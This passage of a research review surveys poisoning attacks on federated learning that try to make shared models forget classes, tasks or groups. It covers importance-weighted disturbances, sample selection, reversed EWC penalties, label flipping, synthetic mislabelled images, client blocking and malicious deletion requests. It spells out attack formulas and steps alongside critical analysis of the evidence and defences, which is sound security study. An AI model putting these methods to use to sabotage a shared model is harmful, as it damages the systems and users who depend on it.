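1. The attacker trains the global model on the compromised clients' data until the loss stops falling, and computes the importance of every weight.
2. It gives a high priority to a chosen fraction of the weights, those with the highest importance, and a low or zero priority to the rest.
3. It multiplies the disturbance by these priorities, weight by weight.
4. It blends the result with its earlier updates, so that smoothed update(t) = ξ × update(t) + (1 − ξ) × smoothed update(t−1). It applies the same kind of smoothing to its estimate of the honest update.

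These steps don't target a particular memory. The attacker computes importance from the loss on all of its data, so the disturbance falls on weights that matter to the model's performance in general. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues computed the importance scores only in the initial round, when the global model had learned almost nothing, and reused them from then on. The scores describe a network that the attacker trained alone, and the paper doesn't check whether the same weights matter to what the federation learns in later rounds.

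### What OBLIVION's results show

The experiments used three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes, with 3,400 clients), CIFAR-10 (500 clients) and Purchase (customer records in 100 classes, with 1,000 clients). The attacker controlled 20% of the clients. The server selected 30 clients per round, about six of them malicious, and training ran for up to 200 rounds.

OBLIVION had its largest effect on FEMNIST under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. When Zhang and colleagues added it to an existing attack called Little Is Enough (LIE), accuracy fell from 69.0% to 29.8%. The effect was usually smaller. Averaged over four robust rules, OBLIVION lowered accuracy by a further 19.5 points when combined with LIE on FEMNIST, but by between 3.5 and 8.1 points in the other eight combinations of base attack and dataset. These figures compare one attack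 with another, and the results include no attack-free run, so they don't show the total damage.

The 29.8% is also a peak. In runs that failed to converge, accuracy rose and then kept falling, and Zhang and colleagues report the highest value. The attacked model's overall accuracy therefore never came near 69.0%, and the gap of 39.2 points is accuracy it failed to gain. If the model forgot anything, it did so during the fall, but the paper doesn't report how far accuracy fell. The rise and fall is still the best sign of forgetting in the paper, but without accuracy for each class, we can't tell whether the model lost some classes and kept others or collapsed on all of them.

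Under plain averaging, accuracy with OBLIVION peaked at 2.4% on both FEMNIST and Purchase, which is close to guessing, so the model had almost nothing to forget. The base attacks alone had already held the peak to 3.8% or less. On CIFAR-10, also under plain averaging, adding OBLIVION to LIE weakened the attack, raising peak accuracy from 11.6% to 17.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two components separately on Purchase, with three base attacks and four robust rules. Importance weighting, the component inspired by forgetting, lowered accuracy by a further 3.8 points on average. Smoothing, which blends updates across rounds, lowered it by 5.9, and both together by 6.4. Smoothing's larger average depends on a single result of 22.1 points. Without that case, importance weighting averages 4.1 points, smoothing 4.4 and the combination 6.8, so the two components look about equally useful.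 Extra damage from importance weighting is also weak evidence of forgetting, because disturbing high-curvature weights should raise the loss whether or not the model forgets anything specific.

### BadSampler and hard examples

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack in which malicious clients leave their data and labels unchanged and only choose which of their own examples to train on, and in what order. Standard training assumes that clients draw examples at random, which the server cannot easily check.

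Order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If a client starts at w_0 and takes a series of steps with learning rate η, it ends at approximately

w_0 − η Σ g_j + η² Σ H_j g_i (second sum over all pairs in which batch i comes before batch j)

where g_j is the gradient for batch j and H_j its matrix of second derivatives, both measured at w_0. The first sum is the same in any order. Only the second sum depends on the order, and it is usually much smaller, because η is small and appears squared.

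BadSampler also changes the first sum, since the client trains on some examples repeatedly and ignores others. It comes in two versions:

- In top-κ sampling, the attacker uses a separate model of its own to score how difficult each example is. The client then trains on the examples with the highest loss. In the main experiments this pool held 64 examples.
- In meta-sampling, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses how difficult the sampled examples should be. It gets a reward when the attacker's own model does worse on validation data.

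The choice of training examples seems to matter far more than their order. Liu and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that only reorders the training data. It lowered a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points, while BadSampler lowered it by 18 to 19 points.

At most 10% of the federation's 100 clients were compromised, and 10% of all clients took part in each of the 250 rounds. The small network reached 59.10% without an attack, 40.92% under top-κ sampling and 39.80% under meta-sampling. FLTrust, a defence that compares each update with one the server computes from trusted data, reduced the drop caused by meta-sampling to 8.98 points. Krum reduced it to 9.09 points and the trimmed mean to 10.06. When only 5% of the clients were compromised, meta-sampling under plain averaging lowered the result by 8.6 points.

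The drop of 19.3 points is surprisingly large for so few attackers. If the server picks 10 clients at random from 100, of which 10 are malicious, a third of rounds will contain no malicious client. The data in this test were also IID, so the honest clients in every round held examples of all classes. The result needs to be replicated, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

### Is a generalisation error the same as forgetting?

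Liu and colleagues connect their attack to forgetting through the bias-variance trade-off. A model's error has a systematic part (bias) and a part that depends on the particular training sample (variance). A model with low bias and high variance can have a small error on its training data and a large one on new data. Liu and colleagues write that such a model is likely to suffer catastrophic forgetting.

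But that condition is usually called overfitting, which is a gap in performance between two sets of data at one moment. Forgetting is a change over time on the same data, so a model can forget without overfitting. If recall on ships drops from 84% to 22% on both training and test pictures, the model has forgotten ships, but the gap between the two sets is still zero. BadSampler's experiments never measure the loss of an earlier skill. Liu and colleagues also score an attack by the highest accuracy the attacked model reaches, so a loss after the peak would not appear in the results.

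The main CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't fit the overfitting account very well either. The gap here is training accuracy minus test accuracy:

| Small network on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.73% | 59.10% | 4.63 |
| BadSampler, top-κ sampling | 43.60% | 40.92% | 2.68 |
| BadSampler, meta-sampling | 49.17% | 39.80% | 9.37 |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrank under top-κ sampling. It doubled under meta-sampling, but training accuracy also fell by 14.6 points, three quarters as much as test accuracy. The simplest explanation is that both attacked models learned less. Overfitting explains more of the damage in some other tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, for example, meta-sampling lowered a logistic regression model's training accuracy by 5.3 points and its test accuracy by 13.0 points.

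The fall in training accuracy also weakens the claim that the malicious clients look normal, because BadSampler is supposed to avoid detection by keeping the training error low. Liu and colleagues also compared the size of clients' second-derivative matrices. The difference between an honest and a malicious client was 57% to 59% larger than between two honest ones. However, a server doesn't normally have access to training accuracy or these matrices, and the robust rules in the experiments removed only about half of the damage.

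*BadSampler* also reports what seems to be the only test of OBLIVION by other researchers. OBLIVION lowered the accuracy of the small CIFAR-10 network by 5.78 points, to 53.32%, under plain averaging and by 2.93 points under FLTrust. In Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy under plain averaging never rose above 18.6%. Liu and colleagues used a different network and compromised at most 10% of the clients, against 20% in the original experiments, which could explain much of the difference. They were also testing a rival to their own method. Still, the result suggests that OBLIVION's effect depends heavily on the set-up.

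### Reversing the penalty that protects old weights

Trinh (2023), in *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studies a setting in which clients learn a sequence of tasks together. Here there are earlier tasks to forget. Trinh's attack, Incremental Forgetting, takes the penalty that EWC uses to hold weights near their old values and reverses its sign. A malicious client minimises

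loss = α × loss on the current task − (1 − α) × Σ λ₁ ln(λ₂ |θ_k − θ*_k|)

where θ_k is the current value of weight k and θ*_k is its value from the previous task. Because of the minus sign, the client's loss falls as the weights move away from their old values. If Trinh had simply reversed EWC's squared penalty, the reward would have grown ever faster with distance and the weights could have run off without limit. The logarithm tempers this. Moving a weight from 0.01 to 0.1 away from its old value earns the same reward as moving it from 0.1 to 1. The first term keeps the client training partly on the current task, which makes its update look more like an honest one.

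The formula leaves out EWC's importance scores, so the reward is the same for a weight that the old task depends on and one that it barely uses. OBLIVION does almost the opposite, keeping the scores but not comparing the weights with their old values. The constant λ₂ has no effect on training because ln(λ₂x) = ln λ₂ + ln x, so it only adds a fixed amount to the loss. Trinh, however, describes it as controlling how fast the reward levels off.

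Trinh split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes and trained for ten rounds on each. The data were IID, 20% of the clients were malicious, and the server used plain averaging. The victims were two methods designed to limit ordinary forgetting. In FedEWC, each client applies EWC to its own training. FedWeIT separates shared weights from task-specific ones and lets clients reuse what others have learned. The table shows how far accuracy differed from a run without an attack, averaged over all rounds:

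| Attack | FedWeIT | FedEWC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Label flipping | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Incremental Forgetting | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| Training on the wrong task's data | 10.2% | 15.1% |
| Sign flipping | 29.7% | 22.0% |
| Sign flipping against all past tasks | 35.2% | 24.7% |

Incremental Forgetting can only begin with the second task, and its figures rise to 10.5% and 14.2% if we leave out the first. These are relative differences by the thesis's formula, so 10% at an accuracy of 20% would mean a difference of only 2 percentage points. Training on the wrong task's data, a much cruder attack, did about as much damage. Incremental Forgetting did slightly better than the cruder attack on FedWeIT, though Trinh calls the difference statistically insignificant, and did worse on FedEWC.

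Sign flipping against all past tasks comes closer to deliberate forgetting. Ordinary sign flipping reverses the client's update for the current task. This version seeks a single update that points away from all the earlier tasks as well, and it did more damage with both methods. But Trinh expects even basic robust rules to reject such an update as an outlier. Incremental Forgetting's main advantage may be that its updates are less conspicuous. In a comparison with five clients, one malicious, they differed from honest updates less than half as much as updates trained on the wrong task did. Trinh did not test any of the attacks against a robust rule.

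The accuracy measure can't show whether the models forgot, because it averages over all the tasks so far, including the current one. Suppose that after two equally large tasks an attack lowers this accuracy from 50% to 40%. Accuracy on the first task may have fallen from 40% to 20%, with the second unchanged at 60%. Or the first may still be at 40%, with the second reaching only 40% instead of 60%. The average is the same in both cases, but the attack caused forgetting only in the first case.

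The models also had little left to forget by the end. Trinh ran a backdoor attack that barely changed average accuracy, yet the models still finished at 4.3% with FedWeIT and 5.3% with FedEWC. Ordinary training had apparently erased most of what they had learned from earlier tasks.

### Federated experiments that measure earlier tasks

The most direct evidence comes from a paper about defence. Zhong, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *SacFL*, split the model into an encoder, which contains every layer but the last, and a decoder, which is the last layer. The server keeps the decoders from earlier tasks. When a client starts a new task, the server combines the client's updated encoder with the old decoders and tests the result on public data that stand in for those tasks. It then calculates

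degradation = (old accuracy − new accuracy) / old accuracy

and averages this over the earlier tasks. In an experiment with five tasks, the second was poisoned, either by label flipping or with a backdoor. The table compares the degradation at the start of that task with the degradation at the start of the honest task that followed:

| Attack and dataset | Start of poisoned task | Start of next honest task |
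|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 65% | 39% |
| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | 45% | 11% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 61% | 22% |
| Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 33% |

In all four comparisons, the poisoned task did more damage to earlier tasks than the honest one. The model had already learned those tasks, so the damage was forgetting rather than a failure to learn. Honest tasks also caused forgetting, and on CIFAR-10 an honest new task could remove 39% of the earlier accuracy.

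The comparison is imperfect, however, because the honest task came later in the same run, when there were more earlier tasks to average over and the attack had already affected the model. Repeating the run with an honest second task would give a better comparison. According to the paper's formula, the server also tests the client's own encoder before averaging it with the others, so the figures show what poisoned training does to one client's copy. Averaging with honest updates would probably dilute the damage.

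In a separate experiment with three tasks, Zhong and colleagues again poisoned the second and measured accuracy over the earlier tasks after aggregation under three robust rules. With label flipping on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 11% under Krum, 8% under the trimmed mean and 2% under the median. On CIFAR-10 it was between 42% and 47%. The comparison has no attack-free run, so although the Fashion-MNIST figures look like severe forgetting, it's unclear how much of the loss came from the poison.

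The same gap affects newer work on language models. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four safety topics in sequence, with three malicious clients out of ten, and retested it on the earlier topics after each new one. Under plain averaging, the safety score on the first topic was 46.62% after training on that topic, then 46.85%, 36.60% and 43.12% after the second, third and fourth topics. Under one existing defence, it was 92.07% after the second topic, 47.55% after the third and 92.54% after the fourth.

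A fall of 44.5 points on an earlier topic is consistent with successful forgetting, and the quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost the behaviour permanently. But the score on the first topic fell after the third topic under every defence that Ma and colleagues tested, including their own. The third topic's data may have caused the drop, with the malicious clients adding to it. The paper's table has no attack-free run that could separate the two effects.

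Neither paper tests an attack meant to make the model forget one earlier task while keeping the others. *PACOL* measured this kind of forgetting, but in a single learner, with no honest clients to dilute the poison.

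## How can the damage be confined to one class or group?

An attacker can make a federated model forget one class in three ways. Malicious clients can train on examples of the class with wrong labels. They can also run training in reverse on those examples, which raises the model's loss on the class. Or the attacker can cut off the clients whose data teaches the model the class, so that training on other data erodes what it learned. All three have worked in federated experiments, although some of the experiments don't show whether the model had learned the class beforehand.

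How far the damage spreads depends on what the target shares with the retained behaviours. Let g be the gradient of the target loss, as before, and r the gradient of the loss on everything else. A selective attacker wants a weight change d for which g · d is large and r · d is zero. Moving along g does the most damage to the target, but to spare the rest, the attacker has to remove the part of that push that lies along r:

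d = g − (g · r / |r|²) × r

Now r · d is zero, and g · d = |g|² × (1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between g and r. If the behaviours depend on different weights, c is zero and the push keeps its full effect on the target. It keeps 75% of that effect at c = 0.5, but only 19% at c = 0.9. A real model has many retained behaviours, each with its own direction to avoid. The formula also holds only for small steps.

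Cutting off clients has a similar limit. Blocking a client's update also removes the information it carries about other classes, including any features they share with the target class. The model keeps its other behaviours only if the remaining clients can supply the same information.

### Overwriting a class with wrong labels

When a malicious client relabels its dog pictures as "cat", papers on the subject call dogs the source class and cats the target class, although dogs are the class the model forgets.

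The last layer of a classifier shows why the damage can stay local. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, h, and the last layer has one row of weights per class, which it multiplies by h to get that class's score. One training step with learning rate η changes the row for class c by

η × (1 − p_c) × h if c is the given label, and −η × p_c × h otherwise

where p_c is the probability that the model currently gives to class c. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a sketch shows a circle and gives 3% to "donut", and a malicious client labels the sketch "donut". The donut row moves by 0.97ηh and the circle row by −0.95ηh, while the other rows together move by only −0.02ηh. For a different image with features h′, the donut score changes by 0.97η(h · h′). If the two images share few features, this is close to zero. If they share many, the other image also drifts towards "donut",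 even though nobody relabelled its class. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a paper on defending against label flipping, makes a related point: the flipped labels should push the last layer against the updates of honest clients that hold the same classes.

*Federated Art Chase* tested almost exactly this case, since its ten clients trained only the last layer of a pretrained sketch classifier. The malicious clients relabelled their circle sketches as donuts for 50 rounds.

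| Malicious clients | Circle data relabelled | Circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

The model could classify circles before the attack, so the attack did make it forget them. The damage affected almost only circles. They made up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying 97.8% of them explains essentially the whole 9.7-point fall in overall accuracy.

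The number of malicious clients mattered less than the share of circle data they held. Five malicious clients achieved nothing because honest clients held most of the circles, while three did some damage because they happened to hold nearly two thirds. When only the last layer trains, federated averaging behaves much like training on the pooled data, where the model learns the false label only if most of the class's examples carry it. An attacker therefore needs to control a large part of the federation to overwrite a common class, but far fewer clients to overwrite a class that few clients hold. This may not hold for networks in which every layer trains, because flipped labels can then also change features that all classes use.

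### Early results on label flipping

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested label flipping on networks trained from scratch. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 clients and ran 200 rounds with five clients in each. When the malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats, recall on dogs fell by about 8 points with 10% of clients malicious, 25 points with 20% and 50 points with 30%. At 40% the model no longer recognised any dogs, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Missing every dog should have lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points, so recall on other classes must have risen. Most of that gain was probably on cats, because a model that classifies every dog as a cat will also miss fewer cats.

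Again apparently with 10% of clients malicious, recall fell by 6.1 points on dogs and rose by 3.0 on cats. Recall on the other eight classes changed by 0.2 points in total. Gains and losses could cancel out in that total, but Tolpegin and colleagues found a similar pattern for all six pairs of classes they tried.

These attacks ran from the first round, so the final drop reflects both forgetting and learning that the attack prevented. Tolpegin and colleagues also ran the attack only before round 75, or only from round 75 onwards. After the early attack, recall recovered quickly and usually ended at the level of a clean run, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. The late attack started after the model's accuracy had begun to level off, and recall on the attacked class dropped sharply in rounds with many malicious clients. This is good evidence of forgetting, but recall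 returned to its baseline as soon as the server selected fewer malicious clients.

The final model therefore depended heavily on which clients took part in the last round. Recall on dogs ended at 57.5% if that round included at least one malicious client and at 73.1% if it included none. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. With five malicious clients among 50 and five places per round, about 58% of rounds contain no malicious client, so an average over runs understates the damage when malicious clients take part in the last round. An attacker can improve the odds by keeping its devices available when honest ones are offline. When malicious clients were much more likely to be selected, average recall over the last 125 rounds fell by more than 20 points.

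The choice of false label also matters, but the best one is hard to predict. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that averages the features of each class and chooses as the false label the class whose average is closest to the victim's. However, Tolpegin and colleagues often did more damage by relabelling aeroplanes as birds than by relabelling dogs as cats, although the clean model confused the first pair in 16 test images and the second in 200. Similar classes may need a smaller change to the model, but they also share more features, so training on one disturbs the other.

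### Generating the mislabelled images

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) replaced relabelled photographs with synthetic images. Their attack uses a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator draws images for a requested label and a discriminator learns to tell them from real images with that label. The malicious client gives the discriminator real images of the attacked class paired with the false label, and marks these pairs as genuine. The generator then learns to draw images that look like the attacked class whenever the client requests the false label, so its images are already mislabelled.

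The experiments covered three industrial tasks: power line defects, steel defects, and surface textures. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious and, starting at round 50 of 200, trained only on poisoned data. By the end, the model gave the false label to an average of 83.97% of test images from the attacked class. (The abstract gives this figure as the improvement over earlier attacks, but the results section puts the improvement at 15.57 to 30.8 points.) Overall accuracy averaged 85.13%, compared with 94.0% without an attack.

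It is unclear how much of that 8.9-point fall came from other classes. On a balanced six-class test, misclassifying 84% of one class should lower accuracy by about 13 points, which is more than the total fall. Either the attacked class made up a small part of the test or the accuracy figure partly leaves it out. Recall on the other classes would settle this, but Liu and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report recall at round 50. The model had probably learned much of the attacked class by then, so the result looks like forgetting, but the amount forgotten is unknown.

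Synthetic images did evade defences clearly better. Against Krum on the texture data, the attack still succeeded on 75% of test images, compared with 15% for ordinary label flipping. Against two other defences, each tested on one dataset, its success rates were 56.5% and 70%. In a two-dimensional projection of the clients' models, the malicious models also lay much closer to the honest ones than under earlier attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator for longer, its images resembled real ones more closely, and the attack became less effective. They argue that the attack had become ordinary label flipping, which conflicts more strongly with honest training.

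When an attacker relabels images of one class as another, a classifier forgets the relabelled class, but a model that generates images also begins to forget the class whose label the attacker used. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) relabelled handwritten characters of one class as another, and the images the model generated for the false label shifted towards the relabelled class.

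### Raising the loss on one class

A client can also attack a class without a false label, by moving the weights along the gradient of the class's loss, which increases that loss. *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method as a step towards reconstructing other clients' private images.

The method exploits honest clients' corrections to the damaged model. When the model does badly on a class, any honest client with an image of that class produces an unusually large gradient for it. This gradient can dominate the averaged update, which the attacker can compute by comparing two successive global models. The attacker then searches for an image that would produce the same gradient.

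To build the damaged model, an attacker with examples of the class alternates two steps:

1. weights = weights + α₁ × gradient of the loss on the target class
2. weights = weights − α₂ × gradient of the loss on other classes

Wei and colleagues added the repair step because raising the loss on one class also harms the others. An attacker without examples of the target class first reconstructs approximate ones from the global model. An attacker who can produce data for every class trains a new model on all classes except the target and teaches it never to predict the target label. The malicious clients then move the global model towards the damaged one over several rounds. They mix the harmful change with an honest update so that the result resembles the previous round's average.

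The side effects depended on how much data the attacker had for the repair. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy was 69.8% without an attack. It rose to 70.8% when the attacker had data for every class, but fell to 62.0% when the attacker had data for the target class and only some of the others. Getting every example of one of the 100 classes wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 1 point, so at least 6.7 of the 7.7 points lost must have come from classes that the attacker meant to spare. Wei and colleagues nevertheless say the attack has no effect on overall test performance.

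The attack began when the model had nearly converged, so a drop in performance on the target class would count as forgetting. But Wei and colleagues measured success by the quality of the reconstructed images and reported overall accuracy, not recall on the target class. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much the attack harmed other classes than of whether the model forgot the target.

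### Cutting off the clients that teach a class

An attacker who controls part of the network can damage a federated model's performance on one class without sending any poisoned updates. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who blocks traffic between the server and selected clients, for example through a compromised router or by jamming wireless signals. Blocking clients at random has little effect on a particular class, so the attacker first has to find the clients whose updates teach the model that class.

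The attacker needs some examples of the target class and a copy of the global model from each round, which it can get by joining as a client. It then calculates

credit = target loss before the round − target loss after the round

If the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can test each client's model and score each client separately. If it is encrypted, the attacker sees only which clients took part in a round, and gives them all the same score based on the change in the global model. The attacker averages each client's scores over the rounds that client took part in, and blocks the clients with the highest averages.

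For example, suppose client A takes part in two rounds, in which the target loss falls by 0.3 and 0.1. Client B takes part in one round in which the loss falls by 0.3 and another in which it rises by 0.4. The average fall is 0.2 for A and −0.05 for B, so the attacker blocks A without reading either client's update.

Severi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (EMNIST), Fashion-MNIST and DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. In the DBPedia experiments, 15 of 60 clients held the target category, which made up 60% of their data, and the server picked ten clients per round. With unencrypted traffic, the attacker found all 15 within 20 rounds. With encrypted traffic, the attacker had found about 12 after 70 rounds, compared with only 7 of 15 in the comparable digit experiment. Severi and colleagues suspect that the categories in DBPedia are more distinct,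 so even under honest training the model forgets the target in rounds when no holder takes part, and the jump in loss helps the attacker identify the missing holders.

Blocking five clients lowered final accuracy on one DBPedia category from 87% to 17% when traffic was unencrypted, and to 22% when it was encrypted. In the unencrypted case, overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. A 70-point loss on one of 14 equally common categories lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, so the other 13 lost almost nothing. This was the largest drop. On Fashion-MNIST, blocking five of the 15 clients that held the target class lowered accuracy on trousers only from 95% to 93%, and on two other classes by 6 and 11 points.

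The 87% and 17% figures also come from two separate runs. In the attacked run, accuracy on the category was 37% at round 150 and 17% at round 300, so the model lost at least 20 points. The rest of the 70-point gap may be forgetting from before round 150 or accuracy that the model never gained. On EMNIST, accuracy on the target kept rising under the attack, so the attack mostly delayed learning. When the attacker blocked six of the nine holders, accuracy rose from 9% at round 50 to 25% at round 100, compared with 92% in the clean run.

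Severi and colleagues then added as many poisoning clients as they blocked. Each poisoning client relabelled its examples of the target category and multiplied its update by ten. Accuracy fell to 0% on the same DBPedia category and to 89% overall. Category accuracy was already 0% at round 150, so the reported figures don't show how much the model had learned about the category before then.

Poisoning alone was more effective than blocking alone until the server began clipping updates, which means shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. Clipping limits the size of malicious updates but can't replace the honest updates that the attacker blocked. With clipping, unencrypted traffic and 15 clients holding examples of one digit, blocking seven clients reduced final accuracy on that digit from 80% to 59%, adding seven poisoners reduced it to 66%, and doing both reduced it to 40%.

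### Selecting useful clients more often

The server can use the same credits to defend the model. Severi and colleagues propose that it identify the clients that improve the target class and double their chance of selection. If it identifies 15 of 60 clients, they fill about half of the places in each round instead of a quarter.

The new selection rule raised accuracy on the DBPedia category under the blocking attack from 17% to 96%, above the 87% in the clean run. The category was scarce to begin with, so selecting the clients that held it more often would probably have helped even without an attack. When blocking was combined with poisoning, accuracy was 3% with the selection rule alone, 0% with clipping alone and 94% with both.

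The defence was much less effective for the digits. When nine clients held the digit and the attacker blocked six of them and added six poisoners, the combined defence raised accuracy from 0% to only 30%, compared with 92% in the clean run. The defence also requires examples of the class and knowledge of which class to protect, since the server can't favour the holders of every class at once. It may not need access to individual updates. The full defence still reached 93% on the DBPedia category when the server had access only to the combined update, as the attacker does when traffic is encrypted.

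### How selective were the attacks?

The table gives changes in percentage points. "Others" means the average over the retained classes unless otherwise noted in the entry. For *Federated Art Chase* and DBPedia, these averages are approximate because they are derived from the overall accuracy and the size of the target class.

| Attack | Target | Others | Had the model learned the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
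| *Federated Art Chase*, all clients relabel circles | −97 | about 0 | Yes |
| *Federated Art Chase*, three of ten clients | −12 | about 0 | Yes |
| Tolpegin and colleagues, dogs relabelled from the start | −6.1 | +3.0 on cats, 0.2 in total on the rest | Unclear, attack began in round 1 |
| Tolpegin and colleagues, late attack on dogs | −15.6 | Not given | Largely |
| Liu and colleagues, synthetic images | 84% get the false label | −8.9 overall | Probably, after 50 clean rounds |
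| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-100, partial data | Not given | At least −6.7 in overall accuracy | Yes, nearly converged |
| Severi and colleagues, five clients blocked | −70 | about 0 | Partly, at least 20 points were a real loss |
| Severi and colleagues, five blocked and five poisoning | −87 | about −1 | Unclear, already 0% at halfway |

The clearest case of targeted forgetting is the least realistic, because every client was malicious. Blocking five clients did nearly as much damage with far fewer resources, but only part of that damage was certainly forgetting. The late attack by Tolpegin and colleagues is the best evidence that a small minority of poisoning clients can make a model forget a class it has learned. The reported loss is the difference between runs with and without a malicious client in the final round, so one honest round could largely undo it.

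### From classes to groups of people

A group of users is usually harder to single out than a class, because groups share the same labels. If malicious clients relabel one group's photographs of dogs as cats, they push the model towards calling everyone's dogs cats, except where it can tell from the pictures which group they came from. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government might use blocking to censor a keyboard's word predictions in a minority language. Speakers of that language would be relatively easy to single out, since few other users type its words.

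In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) designed a model-poisoning attack that widens the gap between demographic groups, such as racial or gender groups, while keeping the model useful overall. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients instead work against fairness during local training. However, an increase in unfairness isn't necessarily forgetting, because the gap between two groups can also widen when the model improves for only one of them. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares how often each group receives a favourable prediction, so it can change even if accuracy stays the same for both.

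An attacker can also choose what to preserve and damage the rest. In *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), a single malicious client tried to keep the model accurate on two classes while making it worse at all the others. The attack produced a clear accuracy gap between the two groups in federations of 3, 10 and 30 clients, although the favoured classes also lost some accuracy with 10 and 30. It started either in the first round or after 80 rounds of clean training. Only a drop after the clean rounds can count as forgetting. Even that would be closer to untargeted poisoning that spares two classes than to the loss of a single behaviour, since most classes were under attack.

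## Can requests to delete data be used to make the model forget?

Attackers can use deletion requests to make a model forget, but the evidence that it can forget a whole class comes from models trained by a single party. In federated experiments, malicious requests have either changed the predictions for a few chosen test samples or wrecked the whole model. A client can also exploit somebody else's request to damage the model's performance on that person's data.

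Federated systems offer deletion mainly for legal reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the GDPR right works when several companies share a machine-learning supply chain. Erasing a stored record doesn't remove what a model learned from it. Federated unlearning is meant to remove that influence too, ideally leaving the model as if it had never been trained on the data.

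### Removing a sample, a class or a client

Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, a survey, distinguish three kinds of removal:

- Sample unlearning removes some of one client's examples, such as one patient's scans from a hospital's data.
- Client unlearning removes everything that one client contributed.
- Class unlearning removes all data with a certain label, and the model should no longer recognise that class.

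Class unlearning is designed to make a model forget a chosen class, so the security question is who may request it. In a face recogniser where each class is a person, that person has an obvious claim to have their class removed. It is harder to see why one hospital should be able to remove a disease from a model it shares with others.

The most reliable way to make a model forget data is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This takes a lot of computation, and some of the original clients may no longer be available. With FedEraser, a common shortcut for removing clients, the server stores past updates, drops the departing client's updates and recalibrates the rest with some further training. According to Ng and colleagues, it is up to four times as fast as retraining. Another shortcut, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to increase its error on the data to be deleted.

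If the deleted data all belong to one class, gradient ascent on them is the same step that Wei and colleagues' attacker used to damage a class. But if the server applies it directly to the global model, updates from honest clients don't dilute it.

### How a deletion can harm other users

Deleting data can lower accuracy for two reasons. The model may need the data, or the unlearning method may remove more than it should:

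total loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after retraining without the data) + (accuracy after retraining − accuracy after the shortcut)

Suppose a model's recall on a rare disease is 84%, and the only hospital with cases of it asks to leave and have its data deleted. Retraining without that hospital might reduce recall to 10%, and a shortcut that avoids full retraining might reduce it to 4%. Of the 80 points lost with the shortcut, 74 come from the deletion itself, and no improvement in unlearning would prevent them. If four other hospitals also had cases, retraining might give 80% and a careless shortcut 30%, so the shortcut would account for 50 of the 54 points lost.

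*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) defines over-unlearning as a model forgetting more after a doctored deletion request than it would after an honest one under the same method. This definition uses the honest request as the baseline instead of retraining. In the paper's example, deleting a tenth of the dog pictures lowers accuracy on dogs by 2 points, to 88%. If a user modifies the same pictures before submitting them and accuracy drops to 80%, the server has over-unlearned.

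*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes attacks that consist only of deletion requests from those that first plant data during training. Some attacks have aims other than forgetting, such as *BadFU* (2025), which uses unlearning to plant a backdoor. Servers also use unlearning to remove an attacker's influence, as in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026). But *FedUP* (2025) warns that malicious clients may trigger unlearning to make the model lose valuable knowledge, or trigger it so often that training never converges.

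### Choosing which data to delete

The idea of malicious forgetting requests comes from work on centralised models. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who cannot alter the training or test data but can ask for some training examples to be deleted. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen test sample a chosen wrong label.

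Finding the best set of examples to delete means making a yes-or-no choice for each one, and there are too many combinations to try. Zhao and colleagues replace each choice with a number between 0 and 1, optimise all the numbers together by gradient descent, and delete the examples whose number is at least 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 67% to 82% of the time across five unlearning methods, compared with 4% to 13% for random deletions. On a health survey about diabetes, it succeeded 74% to 100% of the time.

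SISA had the lowest figure on each dataset. It splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and retrains only the models whose data included the deleted examples. This removes the deleted data's influence completely, so SISA's 67% on CIFAR-10 can't be explained by over-unlearning and came from the attacker choosing examples that the model depended on.

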